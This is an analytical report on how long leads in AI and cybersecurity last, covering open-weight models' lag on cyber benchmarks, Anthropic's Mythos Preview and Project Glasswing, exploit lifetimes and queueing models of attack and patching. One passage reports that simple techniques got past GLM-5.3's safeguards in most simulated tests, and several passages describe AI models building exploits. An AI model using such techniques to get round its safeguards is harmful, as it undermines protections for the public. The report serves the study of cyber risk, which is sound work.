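Even the tie depends on which tests are used. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra behind Fable 5.2 overall but ahead of it on a test of scientific research tasks. The two companies' previous models also split the lead. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a record score in mathematics but puts it three points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

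### How followers catch up

Selling a model shows rivals what is possible, even if the leader keeps its methods secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained the model. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, which scores higher than o1-preview on Epoch's index. DeepSeek published R1's training method along with its weights, so later followers did not have to work out the method themselves.

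But matching a leading model's score is easier than matching it as a product. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the open-weight models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Abilities also keep spreading after the first rival has matched them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

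Knowledge also spreads when researchers change jobs. Even if they take no code with them, they remember which experiments failed, so their new employer can skip those. Many leading AI companies are in California, where contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor are generally void.

A follower can also use distillation, which means sending many questions to the leader's model and training its own model to give similar answers. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that models distilled without permission look comparable to the original on some benchmarks but lack its full performance. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was true a few months earlier but no longer holds consistently, and cites the cyber abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. If the memorandum is right, some benchmarks make these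 followers look closer to the leader than they are.

Distillation works only if the follower can use the leader's model. A company can prevent it by keeping its model to itself, but it then gives up revenue from selling access.

Finally, followers need computing power, both to train a model and to run the many experiments that come first. They can't copy this from the leader, which is why governments have tried to restrict it.

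### The lag on cyber tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. Internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a website. Some need only a general technical background, while others need an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it.

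The seven-month figure comes from a longer test called The Last Ones, in which a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 stalled after getting as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier.

AISI has only a few such networks, so it treats this comparison as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or loses track of what it is doing in a long task. The networks have no active defenders, so success there doesn't guarantee success against a real company. However, AISI did little to maximize the open-weight models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

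The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached similar results for GLM-5.2. It judged the model's general abilities comparable to those of a closed model released six months earlier, and its cyber abilities comparable to those of one released four months earlier.

In October 2026, Epoch estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, using a version of its index built from security tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, which falls between the best closed models' scores of 157 in March and 165 in April. By October, the best closed models had reached 171, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

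| Measured by | Abilities | Period | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | general | January 2023 – October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | general | January – May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | cyber | most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | cyber | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | general | July 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI | cyber | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

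A model can be dangerous without being at the frontier. In a controlled test by Epoch, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

### How long Mythos Preview stayed ahead

The best-documented lead of 2026 was in hacking. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic called it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own.

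OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later, and it roughly matched Mythos Preview in test results that AISI published on 30 April. AISI's short tasks were already too easy to separate the two models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers the six longest of these tasks, which take human experts at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same for the sixth once AISI lifted a limit on how much text the model could process.

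A newer version of Mythos Preview then moved ahead again, completing The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. This is weak evidence, because with so few attempts, two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large in Mythos Preview's favour almost one time in five. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

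This lead did not last long either. By 23 June OpenAI had updated its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber, which outperformed Anthropic's later Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

Open-weight models took longer. In mid-August, Z.ai presented GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically on cyber tasks, but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. On Epoch's cyber index, however, GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview in October.

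Anthropic's researchers concluded on 29 September that models with comparable abilities "have now arrived". Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI also met little resistance from the safeguards of earlier open-weight models.

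Mythos Preview's initial lead over its closest competitor lasted just over two weeks, but attackers who needed a model they could download and run without supervision had to wait about five months.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to use those months for defence. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Repairs remain in place after rivals catch up, so the project's benefits could outlast Anthropic's lead.

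The partners found flaws quickly, with more than 10,000 serious ones by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In the open-source projects, the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them.

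Repairs went much more slowly. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had repaired 75. Anthropic gave three reasons. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time was left. They release some repairs without announcing them, which makes those repairs easy to miss. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

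The first reason no longer applies. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) track Anthropic's public ledger of flaws from the open-source scan.

| Open-source scan | 22 May | Early September | 9 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
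| Published in the ledger | – | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 75 (serious flaws only) | 202 | 217 |

By November, Anthropic had published 19% of its findings, and the ledger listed 0.6% as fixed. Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

The ledger probably understates the number of repairs. In September, Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 repaired flaws, about twice as many as the ledger. Partners also repaired their own products. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than the ledger lists for all open-source projects. Companies that scan their own code can repair it without waiting for an outside volunteer. Business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

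VulnCheck also doubts the quality of the findings. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. By November the ledger listed 1,654 duplicates, and the maintainers of curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Attackers had used two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck sells rival information about flaws, but it draws these numbers largely from Anthropic's records.

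In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) calls the launch a "fantastic PR move", finds something "fishy" in the data, and objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust it without releasing details. He also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. AISI's results can't settle this, because AISI tested whether a model can carry out an attack on simulated networks, while Glasswing depends on finding unknown flaws in code. If Schneier is right, Anthropic's lead was smaller than it claimed.

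Even by Anthropic's account, Glasswing led to few repairs in open-source software before its lead ended. When GLM-5.3 came out, the ledger showed about 200 repairs from five months of work. While a flaw waits in Anthropic's queue, users remain exposed, and someone using a different model may find it first. Maintainers had repaired 18 of the flaws in the September ledger before Anthropic reported them. Repairs were limited by the same human work that slows patching generally, so a longer lead would have helped only if maintainers had also had more time or staff.

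### What public comparisons miss

The main objection to all these measurements is that they cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch acknowledges that leading companies don't always release their best models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. A company may have used a model internally for months before its first public score. The true lag is

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay,

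where each delay runs from the day a company has a model to the day outsiders can measure it. If the measured lag is four months, the leader waited three months and the follower one, the follower is really six months behind.

Leading companies probably take longer on average to release their models, since they have more reason to hold them back. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, and its first general release of a comparable model, Fable 5, came in June. The cryptographic discoveries of late 2026 also came from unreleased models. But they suggest that the gap between the top companies' unreleased models is small, because Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses independently. The discoveries provide no such evidence about Chinese developers or open-weight models.

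The tests may also make followers look closer to the leader than they are. Developers of open-weight models seem to optimise more aggressively for public benchmarks, and their models seem to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models' performance.

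Epoch tested models on 11 tasks from its own office work, such as data analysis and writing short research articles, and the results also suggest a larger practical gap. No model reliably met Epoch's standards. The best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks, but the open-weight models struggled even with those.

### Chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that China lacks the chips and data to compete at the frontier.

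Chinese models are closer to American ones than the gap in computing power would suggest. That gap is sevenfold, or almost three doublings. New capacity worldwide doubles every nine months, so if China's total grew at that pace, it would take about two years to reach the present American level, but the measured lag between models is only four to seven months. The comparison is rough, because each country's chips are divided among many companies and uses, and Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Still, it suggests that followers make up for much of their shortage with published methods, distillation and more efficient models. In AISI's tests, an attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far.

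It is unclear how much the chip controls have lengthened Chinese companies' lag, since nobody can observe how fast they would have advanced with unrestricted chips. After more than three years of controls, the lag was still only months. Companies not subject to the controls can also catch up in large steps. Google's best score rose from 157 in early September to 166 in mid-October, a gain equal to almost eight months of frontier progress, although the earlier score came from a model in its smaller Flash line.

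Chips also limit what a follower can do after it has caught up. If two companies have equally good models but one can run seven times as many copies, that company is more capable at tasks such as searching for software flaws or conducting research. Benchmark scores don't show this difference because they measure one copy at a time.

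## Why some computational advantages last for years

Most of the leads described so far lasted days or months. Others have lasted for years because rivals did not know about them, could not tell when someone was using them, could not keep up with a steady supply of new ones, or lacked something they could not copy as easily as software.

### Rivals do not know

The best data on secret advantages come from a private group that develops exploits, partly for the market that supplies governments. Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 of the group's exploits from 2002 to 2016 in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND calls the group BUSBY to conceal its identity. Ablon and Bogart counted an exploit as dead once someone outside the group had publicly disclosed the underlying flaw, usually along with a patch.

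Ablon and Bogart estimated how long exploits live from the 127 that had a known starting date and were clearly either alive or dead. About half were still alive when the data ended, so Ablon and Bogart fitted a model to project the remaining lifetimes. The model gave a life expectancy of 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8 years). A quarter of the exploits died within about 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The group typically needed only 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, which left most of the exploit's life for using it. Neither the type of flaw nor the operating system reliably predicted a long life, so the group could not tell in advance which exploits would last.

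The study is also widely quoted for a second figure, a 5.7% chance that someone else will discover a zero-day within a year. The two figures seem to conflict. If 5.7% of exploits died each year, they would live for about 17 years on average. A life expectancy of 6.9 years instead implies a yearly death rate of

1 − e^(−1/6.9) ≈ 13.5%.

The 5.7% is the share of its stockpile that an agency can expect to lose in a typical year. For each year of data, Ablon and Bogart removed the exploits that had already died and calculated what share of the rest died that year. They then took the median of these shares. The shares varied widely, and a few bad years raise an average much more than a median. The stockpile also included exploits that they had left out of the life expectancy, such as those whose flaws had disappeared by accident when the software's maker rewrote the code. These made the stockpile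 larger without adding any discoveries. An agency that wants to know how long a new exploit will work should use the life expectancy of 6.9 years instead.

#### Higher rates of rediscovery

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found that people rediscover flaws more often. Of the 2,679 serious flaws they collected, at least two parties had independently reported 12.7%. The share was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for the Android operating system and 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL, though the OpenSSL figure is based on only two cases.

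The studies differ most over short periods. Within three months, a second party had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws. In the RAND data, outsiders typically found less than 1% of the stockpile in that time.

Much of the difference comes from which flaws each study counted. Herr and colleagues counted any flaw that two people reported, including people who look for whatever earns a reward fastest. BUSBY's researchers chose flaws that its customers could use in operations, and they may have searched in different places with different methods. The figures in *Taking Stock* may also be too low, because hardly anyone reports a flaw again once a patch is out and software projects keep poor records of duplicates. For example, two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. RAND's figures are therefore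 the better guide to the exploits of a skilled and secretive group, while the higher rates better fit flaws that ordinary researchers find.

Neither study measures what an intelligence agency most needs to know. Clary (2017) points out in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that RAND counted how often flaws became public, but the greater danger is that a foreign agency finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret. The RAND study doesn't cover theft either. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, a Windows exploit, for more than five years. After learning that someone had stolen it, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The thieves published the exploit in April, and in May the WannaCry worm used it to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers.

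#### Whether AI has shortened these lives

Several open-source maintainers now assume that when one person finds a flaw with AI, others will soon find it too. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that "maybe a third" of the valid flaws in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, describes independent groups using AI to find the same flaw before its embargo ends. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, sees duplicate reports within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Torvalds goes further, calling flaws found by AI "pretty much by definition not secret" (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*).

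Experiments show less overlap than this suggests. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models search twelve core components of Windows. Together the models found 70 previously unknown flaws, but only 16 were found by more than one model. Often a model found a flaw in a function that another model had already examined without reporting anything.

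A second experiment helps reconcile these results with the maintainers' experience. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave models the source files in which AI had already found a flaw. The models found most of the flaws again, but never all in one run. Repeated runs found more, and using different models helped further because they missed different flaws. If a single run has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of 20 independent runs finds it is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A single attacker with one model may well miss a flaw that the whole community of researchers soon finds.

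The Windows experiment also gives a rough idea of how long such flaws survive. The models searched a version from December 2025, and Kim and colleagues then tried the findings on the version from September 2026. Of the 248 findings, 44% still worked, but so did only 10 of the 64 most serious, which could let an attacker run code or gain extra privileges. If the flaws had the life expectancy that RAND found, about 90% would have survived those nine months.

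This comparison exaggerates the change. If an AI model can find a flaw, other people probably can too, whereas BUSBY picked its flaws for skilled customers to use. Some models may also have seen the repairs in their training data, although Kim and colleagues estimate that this affected at most 27 findings. Still, someone who had found these serious flaws in December 2025 would have lost most of them within nine months.

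Public records also suggest that old flaws are being found faster. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often from July to October 2026 as in 2025. If the number of hidden flaws stayed about the same, each became 6 to 11 times as likely to be found in a given month. That would cut RAND's 6.9-year life expectancy for stockpiled flaws to roughly 8 to 14 months. This is only an illustration, because stockpiled flaws may be harder to find than the ones reported, and outside the Linux kernel the records give a flaw's age in only 2 to 3% of cases. Few records name the tool that found the flaw, so it is also unclear how much of the increase is due to AI.

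It is harder to tell whether AI is finding the flaws that attackers already hold. *AI finds plenty of security flaws but almost none of them get exploited* (Joos, 2026) reports that VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws from the first half of 2026 to AI and found confirmed attacks on 14 of them. But careful attackers leave little evidence, so the true overlap could be larger. Nobody has repeated RAND's study with a secret stockpile from the past two years. Secret exploits probably last less time now, but the evidence doesn't show how much less.

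#### A codebreaking method kept secret for 16 years

In 1974 a team at IBM was designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which American banks and government agencies used for decades. The team discovered a general way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis.

The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages, with the two messages in each pair differing in the same few bits. In a weak cipher, certain differences between the encrypted versions occur far more often than by chance. These differences depend on the key, so the attacker can work out parts of it by comparing enough pairs.

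The NSA apparently knew the method already and asked IBM to keep it secret. IBM strengthened the cipher's substitution tables against the attack but didn't explain how it had chosen them, which led outsiders to suspect that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method, which they had discovered independently. It worked very well against FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987. Their best attack on the full DES needed 2^47 chosen messages, far too many to be practical. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed in 1994 that the team had known about the attack. He explained that publishing it would have reduced the United States' lead over other countries in cryptography.

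IBM independently discovered the method the NSA already knew, but the advantage lasted until people who had no reason to keep quiet discovered it too. That became more likely as more academics took up cryptography. The NSA's gains from the method remain secret.

The designers' secret knowledge also had gaps. In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published a different attack on DES, linear cryptanalysis, which needed only about 2^43 messages. The designers do not seem to have protected DES against it.

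### Using the advantage leaves no visible trace

Rivals can't respond to an attack they haven't noticed, even if they know such an attack is possible. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder return to a network. Intruders in the break-ins that involved it went unnoticed for an average of 393 days, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). The median was 14 days for all the break-ins Mandiant investigated in 2025, and 122 days for espionage. An average and a median are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

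The intruders hide in equipment that companies rarely monitor. Most security software runs on laptops and ordinary servers, and it usually can't run on the appliances that connect a company to the internet or the systems that host its virtual machines. From there, the intruders log in with valid passwords and use tools that are already installed, so their activity looks like an administrator's. Some also delete the logs.

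Companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days. If such a company discovers an intruder 393 days after the break-in, it has no logs from the first 303 days and may be unable to tell how the intruder got in or what they copied.

How long an attacker can stay hidden depends on what the attacker wants. A spy can read messages for a year without changing anything, but a criminal who locks up a company's files has to tell the company to get paid. In 44% of the ransomware cases, the victim learned of the break-in from the attacker. A fund can't hide its trades completely either, because its orders move the price, so its signal can lose value even if no competitor learns the formula.

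Intrusions that nobody has discovered may have lasted even longer. But once investigators know what a hidden program looks like, they can search for it elsewhere, so one discovery could end many intrusions. For example, Mandiant released a free scanner for BRICKSTORM in September 2025.

### The holder renews the advantage faster than it fades

Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund has made money from short-lived trading signals since 1988. According to the journalist Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, the fund earned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees up to 2018. No single signal accounts for these returns. The fund makes a huge number of trades, and Robert Mercer, who later helped run the firm, said it was right on only 50.75% of them.

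Suppose a fund finds n new signals a year. Each earns v a year at first and has a half-life of h years. Once the fund has been running for long enough, its yearly income settles at

n × v × h / ln 2.

A fund that finds 20 new signals a year, each starting at $10 million a year in income with a half-life of one year, would eventually earn about $289 million a year. If crowding cut the half-life to six months, the fund would need 40 new signals a year to earn the same amount. A competitor who copied one signal would take only a small part of the fund's income, and the fund would soon lose most of that part anyway as the signal decayed.

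A competitor would gain more by copying the way the fund finds signals. Renaissance has therefore kept its methods secret and its staff turnover low. When two of its researchers left for the hedge fund Millennium in 2003, Renaissance sued.

Trading costs have limited how much Medallion can invest profitably. Suppose that a signal predicts a gain of 0.4%, and that each extra $1 million the fund invests raises its trading costs by 0.01 percentage points. After costs, the fund gains 0.2%, or $40,000, on $20 million, but only $30,000 on $30 million and nothing on $40 million. Renaissance closed Medallion to new outside investors in 1993, later bought out the remaining ones, and for years kept the fund at around $10 billion by paying out the profits. If the fund could have reinvested all its profits at 39% a year, $10 billion would have grown to more than $7 trillion in 20 years.

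Renaissance's larger funds for outside investors hold shares for longer than Medallion does and have done much worse. In 2020 Medallion gained 76% after fees, while the largest of the outside funds lost about 20%. Medallion's returns reflect borrowing as well as the quality of its signals, because it trades mostly with borrowed money, which multiplies gains and losses. The public figures also come from press reports rather than published accounts.

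High-frequency traders similarly have to renew their speed. Matthew Baron, Jonathan Brogaard, Björn Hagströmer and Andrei Kirilenko studied such firms in 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014, using records from the Swedish financial regulator that identified each firm. They measured speed by how quickly a firm could submit a new order after someone traded against one of its existing orders. The fastest firms tended to stay the fastest and keep earning the most, even as everyone's equipment improved.

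A firm's speed relative to its rivals mattered more than its absolute speed. When the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections in 2011 and 2012, firms that moved up in the speed ranking by buying them earned more. A firm that only kept pace with its rivals didn't improve its rank, so it had no similar reason to earn more. This supports the earlier distinction between briefly leading one race and staying in the small group of firms that win most races.

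Baron and his co-authors measured trading revenue, not profit after the cost of equipment. A firm could keep its rank for years and still spend much of that revenue on keeping it. Five years of data from one country also can't show how long such a ranking lasts, or how much it reflects speed rather than better management.

### Rivals lack something they cannot copy

A rival with the same software still can't quickly acquire customers, capital or a large stock of chips. Data on how people use a search engine is another such resource, and the records of the American antitrust case against Google contain unusually detailed evidence about it.

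Google's founders published the idea behind their original ranking method in 1998, and competitors could build on it, but they did not have Google's users. Users' clicks show which results were useful, and a search engine can use them to improve later results. Better results attract more users, who produce more data.

In August 2024 the court found that Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its competitors combined. Microsoft's Bing would need 17.5 years to collect as much data as Google collected in 13 months, so Bing falls further behind every day even if its software is equally good. The difference matters most for rare searches. In one comparison of 3.7 million different search phrases, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

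Google's share of general searches in the United States rose from about 80% in 2009 to almost 90% in 2020. Its contracts contributed to this as well as its data. Google paid more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, and a court ruled that these contracts had illegally protected its monopoly. The contracts also kept supplying Google with data, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

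Rivals can sometimes get such data indirectly. In late 2010 Google planted artificial results for about 100 nonsense searches, and its engineers ran those searches in Microsoft's browser. Some of the artificial results soon appeared on Bing. Microsoft acknowledged that it learned from the clicks of users who had agreed to share them. This resembles the way followers train AI models on a leader's answers, but it gave Microsoft only a small part of the data Google had.

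Google's search data are scarce only because rivals can't collect them, and they are easy to copy once collected. In September 2025 a court ordered Google to share part of its search index and user data with qualified competitors. A court can't create more chips by ordering a company to share them, which is one reason controls on chips affect rivals differently from secrecy about software.

### Lasting advantages and lasting supplies

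| Case | How long it lasted | Why it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUSBY's exploits | 6.9 years on average | software makers did not know the flaws | others found and published the flaws |
| EternalBlue | reportedly over 5 years | Microsoft did not know the flaw | theft, then a patch |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 16 years, 1974–1990 | those who knew it kept quiet | academics found and published it |
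| BRICKSTORM intrusions | 393 days on average | victims could not see the intruders | detection |
| Medallion fund | over 30 years | new signals replaced old ones | has not ended |
| Fastest traders in Sweden | at least 5 years, 2010–2014 | leading firms kept upgrading | had not ended when the data did |
| Google's search data | at least 16 years, 2009–2025 | rivals had too few users | court ordered Google to share some data in 2025 |

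Differential cryptanalysis was a single long-lasting advantage, and one publication ended it. Medallion has a lasting supply of short-lived advantages, so it can survive the loss of any one of them. Someone with such a supply can use each advantage freely, even if doing so means losing it, whereas someone with a single secret has to limit its use to avoid giving it away.

The size of a stockpile of exploits depends on how fast a group finds flaws and how long each exploit works. BUSBY found about 15 flaws a year. With an average exploit life of 6.9 years, such a group would end up with roughly 100 working exploits at any time (15 × 6.9). If the average life fell to 14 months, it would have only about 17, unless it found flaws six times as fast. Lbath and colleagues see no sign so far that old flaws are running out, so a group that searches faster could keep its stockpile full even if each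 exploit soon stops working.

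## What happens when attack and response both speed up

Faster computers shorten both the time an advantage lasts and the time its holder needs to profit from it. If they shorten both by the same factor, the outcome stays the same. Let C be the conversion time and W the window. When every step on both sides runs k times faster,

(C / k) / (W / k) = C / W.

A holder who needed 60 days and had 42 now needs 6 days and has 4.2, which is still too few.

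But if new software flaws also appear k times as often, attackers win the same share of contests but k times as many per year. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a model where each flaw stays open until someone patches or exploits it. When flaws, attacks and patches all came four times as fast, the number of open flaws stayed the same, but exploits rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. When flaws and attacks sped up but patching did not, exploits rose to 13.23.

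These figures seem too low. At the original speed, 5 flaws appear per unit of time and defenders patch at most 2.5, so attackers must eventually exploit at least 2.5. The same reasoning gives at least 17.5 exploits per unit of time when patching does not speed up. The fourfold rise still holds, because speeding up every process in the model equally only changes the unit of time.

### Steps that do not speed up

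In practice, computers speed up some steps far more than others. Suppose defenders start only when the attack starts, and need 2 days to notice it, 10 to develop a fix and 30 to deploy it. The attacker needs 50 days of computational work and 10 days of physical work, such as getting someone into a building.

| What runs ten times faster | Window | Conversion time | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 days | 60 days | fails |
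| Every step on both sides | 4.2 days | 6 days | fails |
| Everything except deployment and physical work | 31.2 days | 15 days | succeeds |
| Everything except physical work | 4.2 days | 15 days | fails |

With deployment unchanged, the defenders save less than 11 of their 42 days, while the attacker saves 45 of 60. A much smaller speed-up would have been enough for the attacker. If only the computational steps run k times faster, the attacker succeeds when

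50/k + 10 < 12/k + 30,

which is true once k exceeds 1.9. The defenders don't need to match the full tenfold speed-up in deployment either. At k = 10, they win if they deploy the fix in less than 13.8 days.

As k grows, the computational steps shrink towards zero, and the outcome depends on the 30 days of deployment and the 10 days of physical work. If deployment takes only 3 days, as in the last row of the table, the physical work alone takes longer than that, so the attacker fails however large k becomes. If the attacker's gain were entirely digital, with no physical work, conversion would take 50/k days against a window of 12/k + 3 days. The attacker would still fail at k = 10 but would win once k exceeded about 12.7.

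Deployment has been hard to speed up, and organisations in Verizon's data still took a median of 43 days to fully fix a flaw. After the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic concluded that checking, reporting and patching flaws, rather than finding them, now limited progress in software security.

Faster searching also gives defenders more to do. In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, Faghani (2026) treats repairs as a queue. If an organisation learns of 20 flaws a week and can repair 50, it keeps up until AI multiplies discoveries by 2.5. Beyond that point, the backlog grows, and overloaded staff get worse at picking out the dangerous flaws. The overload may be temporary, because once searchers have found the old flaws, they can't keep finding new ones faster than programmers introduce them.

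Faghani also simulated a network in which AI had multiplied discoveries by eight. Doubling repair capacity reduced the risk score to 0.66, while weakening the connections between systems by 60% left it at 0.83. Faghani nevertheless writes in the abstract that limiting connections can work better than faster repair in networks of this kind. The simulation uses assumed values, so it can't show which measure would help a real company more.

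### A model with many flaws and many attackers

The worked example has one attacker and one flaw. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) model a stream of flaws, each of which can attract more attackers the longer it stays open.

New flaws appear at a rate γ. The defender discovers each one at a rate δ, so discovery takes 1/δ on average. Discovered flaws join a queue, and the defender patches them one at a time at a rate μ. The spare patching rate is μ − γ. If the defender can patch two flaws a week and one new flaw appears each week, the spare rate is one flaw a week, and an average of one week passes between a flaw's discovery and the completion of its patch.

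Each active attacker attracts others at a rate λ, and some attackers also arrive on their own. An attacker exploits the flaw at a rate θ and then leaves. The number of attackers therefore grows at the rate κ = λ − θ. Cosandal and colleagues prove that the expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if

κ < δ and κ < μ − γ.

The expected number of attackers grows roughly as e^(κt), while the chance that a flaw is still open falls at the slower of the two defensive rates. If the number of attackers grows faster than that chance falls, the few flaws that stay open unusually long attract so many exploits that the average number per flaw has no upper limit, even though most flaws attract only a limited number.

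In Cosandal and colleagues' example, AI doubles the attackers' rates of attraction and arrival and the defender's rates of discovery and patching. A second set of numbers, chosen for this report as a check, gives the same result.

| | Published example | After doubling | Check | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction of attackers, λ | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Exploit rate, θ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
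| **Attacker growth, κ = λ − θ** | **0.15** | **0.55** | **0.5** | **2** |
| **Discovery, δ** | **0.25** | **0.5** | **0.8** | **1.6** |
| Patching, μ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| New flaws, γ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| **Spare patching, μ − γ** | **0.2** | **1.2** | **1** | **3** |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | unlimited | finite | unlimited |

In the check, λ doubles but θ stays at 1, so attacker growth quadruples from 0.5 to 2. The spare patching rate triples for a similar reason. Discovery only doubles, from 0.8 to 1.6, so attacker growth overtakes it.

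This result is consistent with the scaling argument, because θ and γ did not speed up. If they double too, attacker growth is 1, discovery is 1.6 and spare patching is 2, and the expected number of exploits does not change. The difference in both examples comes from keeping θ fixed. The expected number stays finite if every rate except γ doubles, but becomes infinite if every rate except θ doubles.

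Cosandal and colleagues keep θ and γ fixed to isolate the effect of the other rates. But AI would probably speed up exploitation too. In the model, faster exploitation slows the growth in the number of attackers, because each one leaves after a single exploit. Real attackers often continue after their first exploit. For example, the attacker behind the PaperCut campaign used the same flaws against hundreds of organisations.

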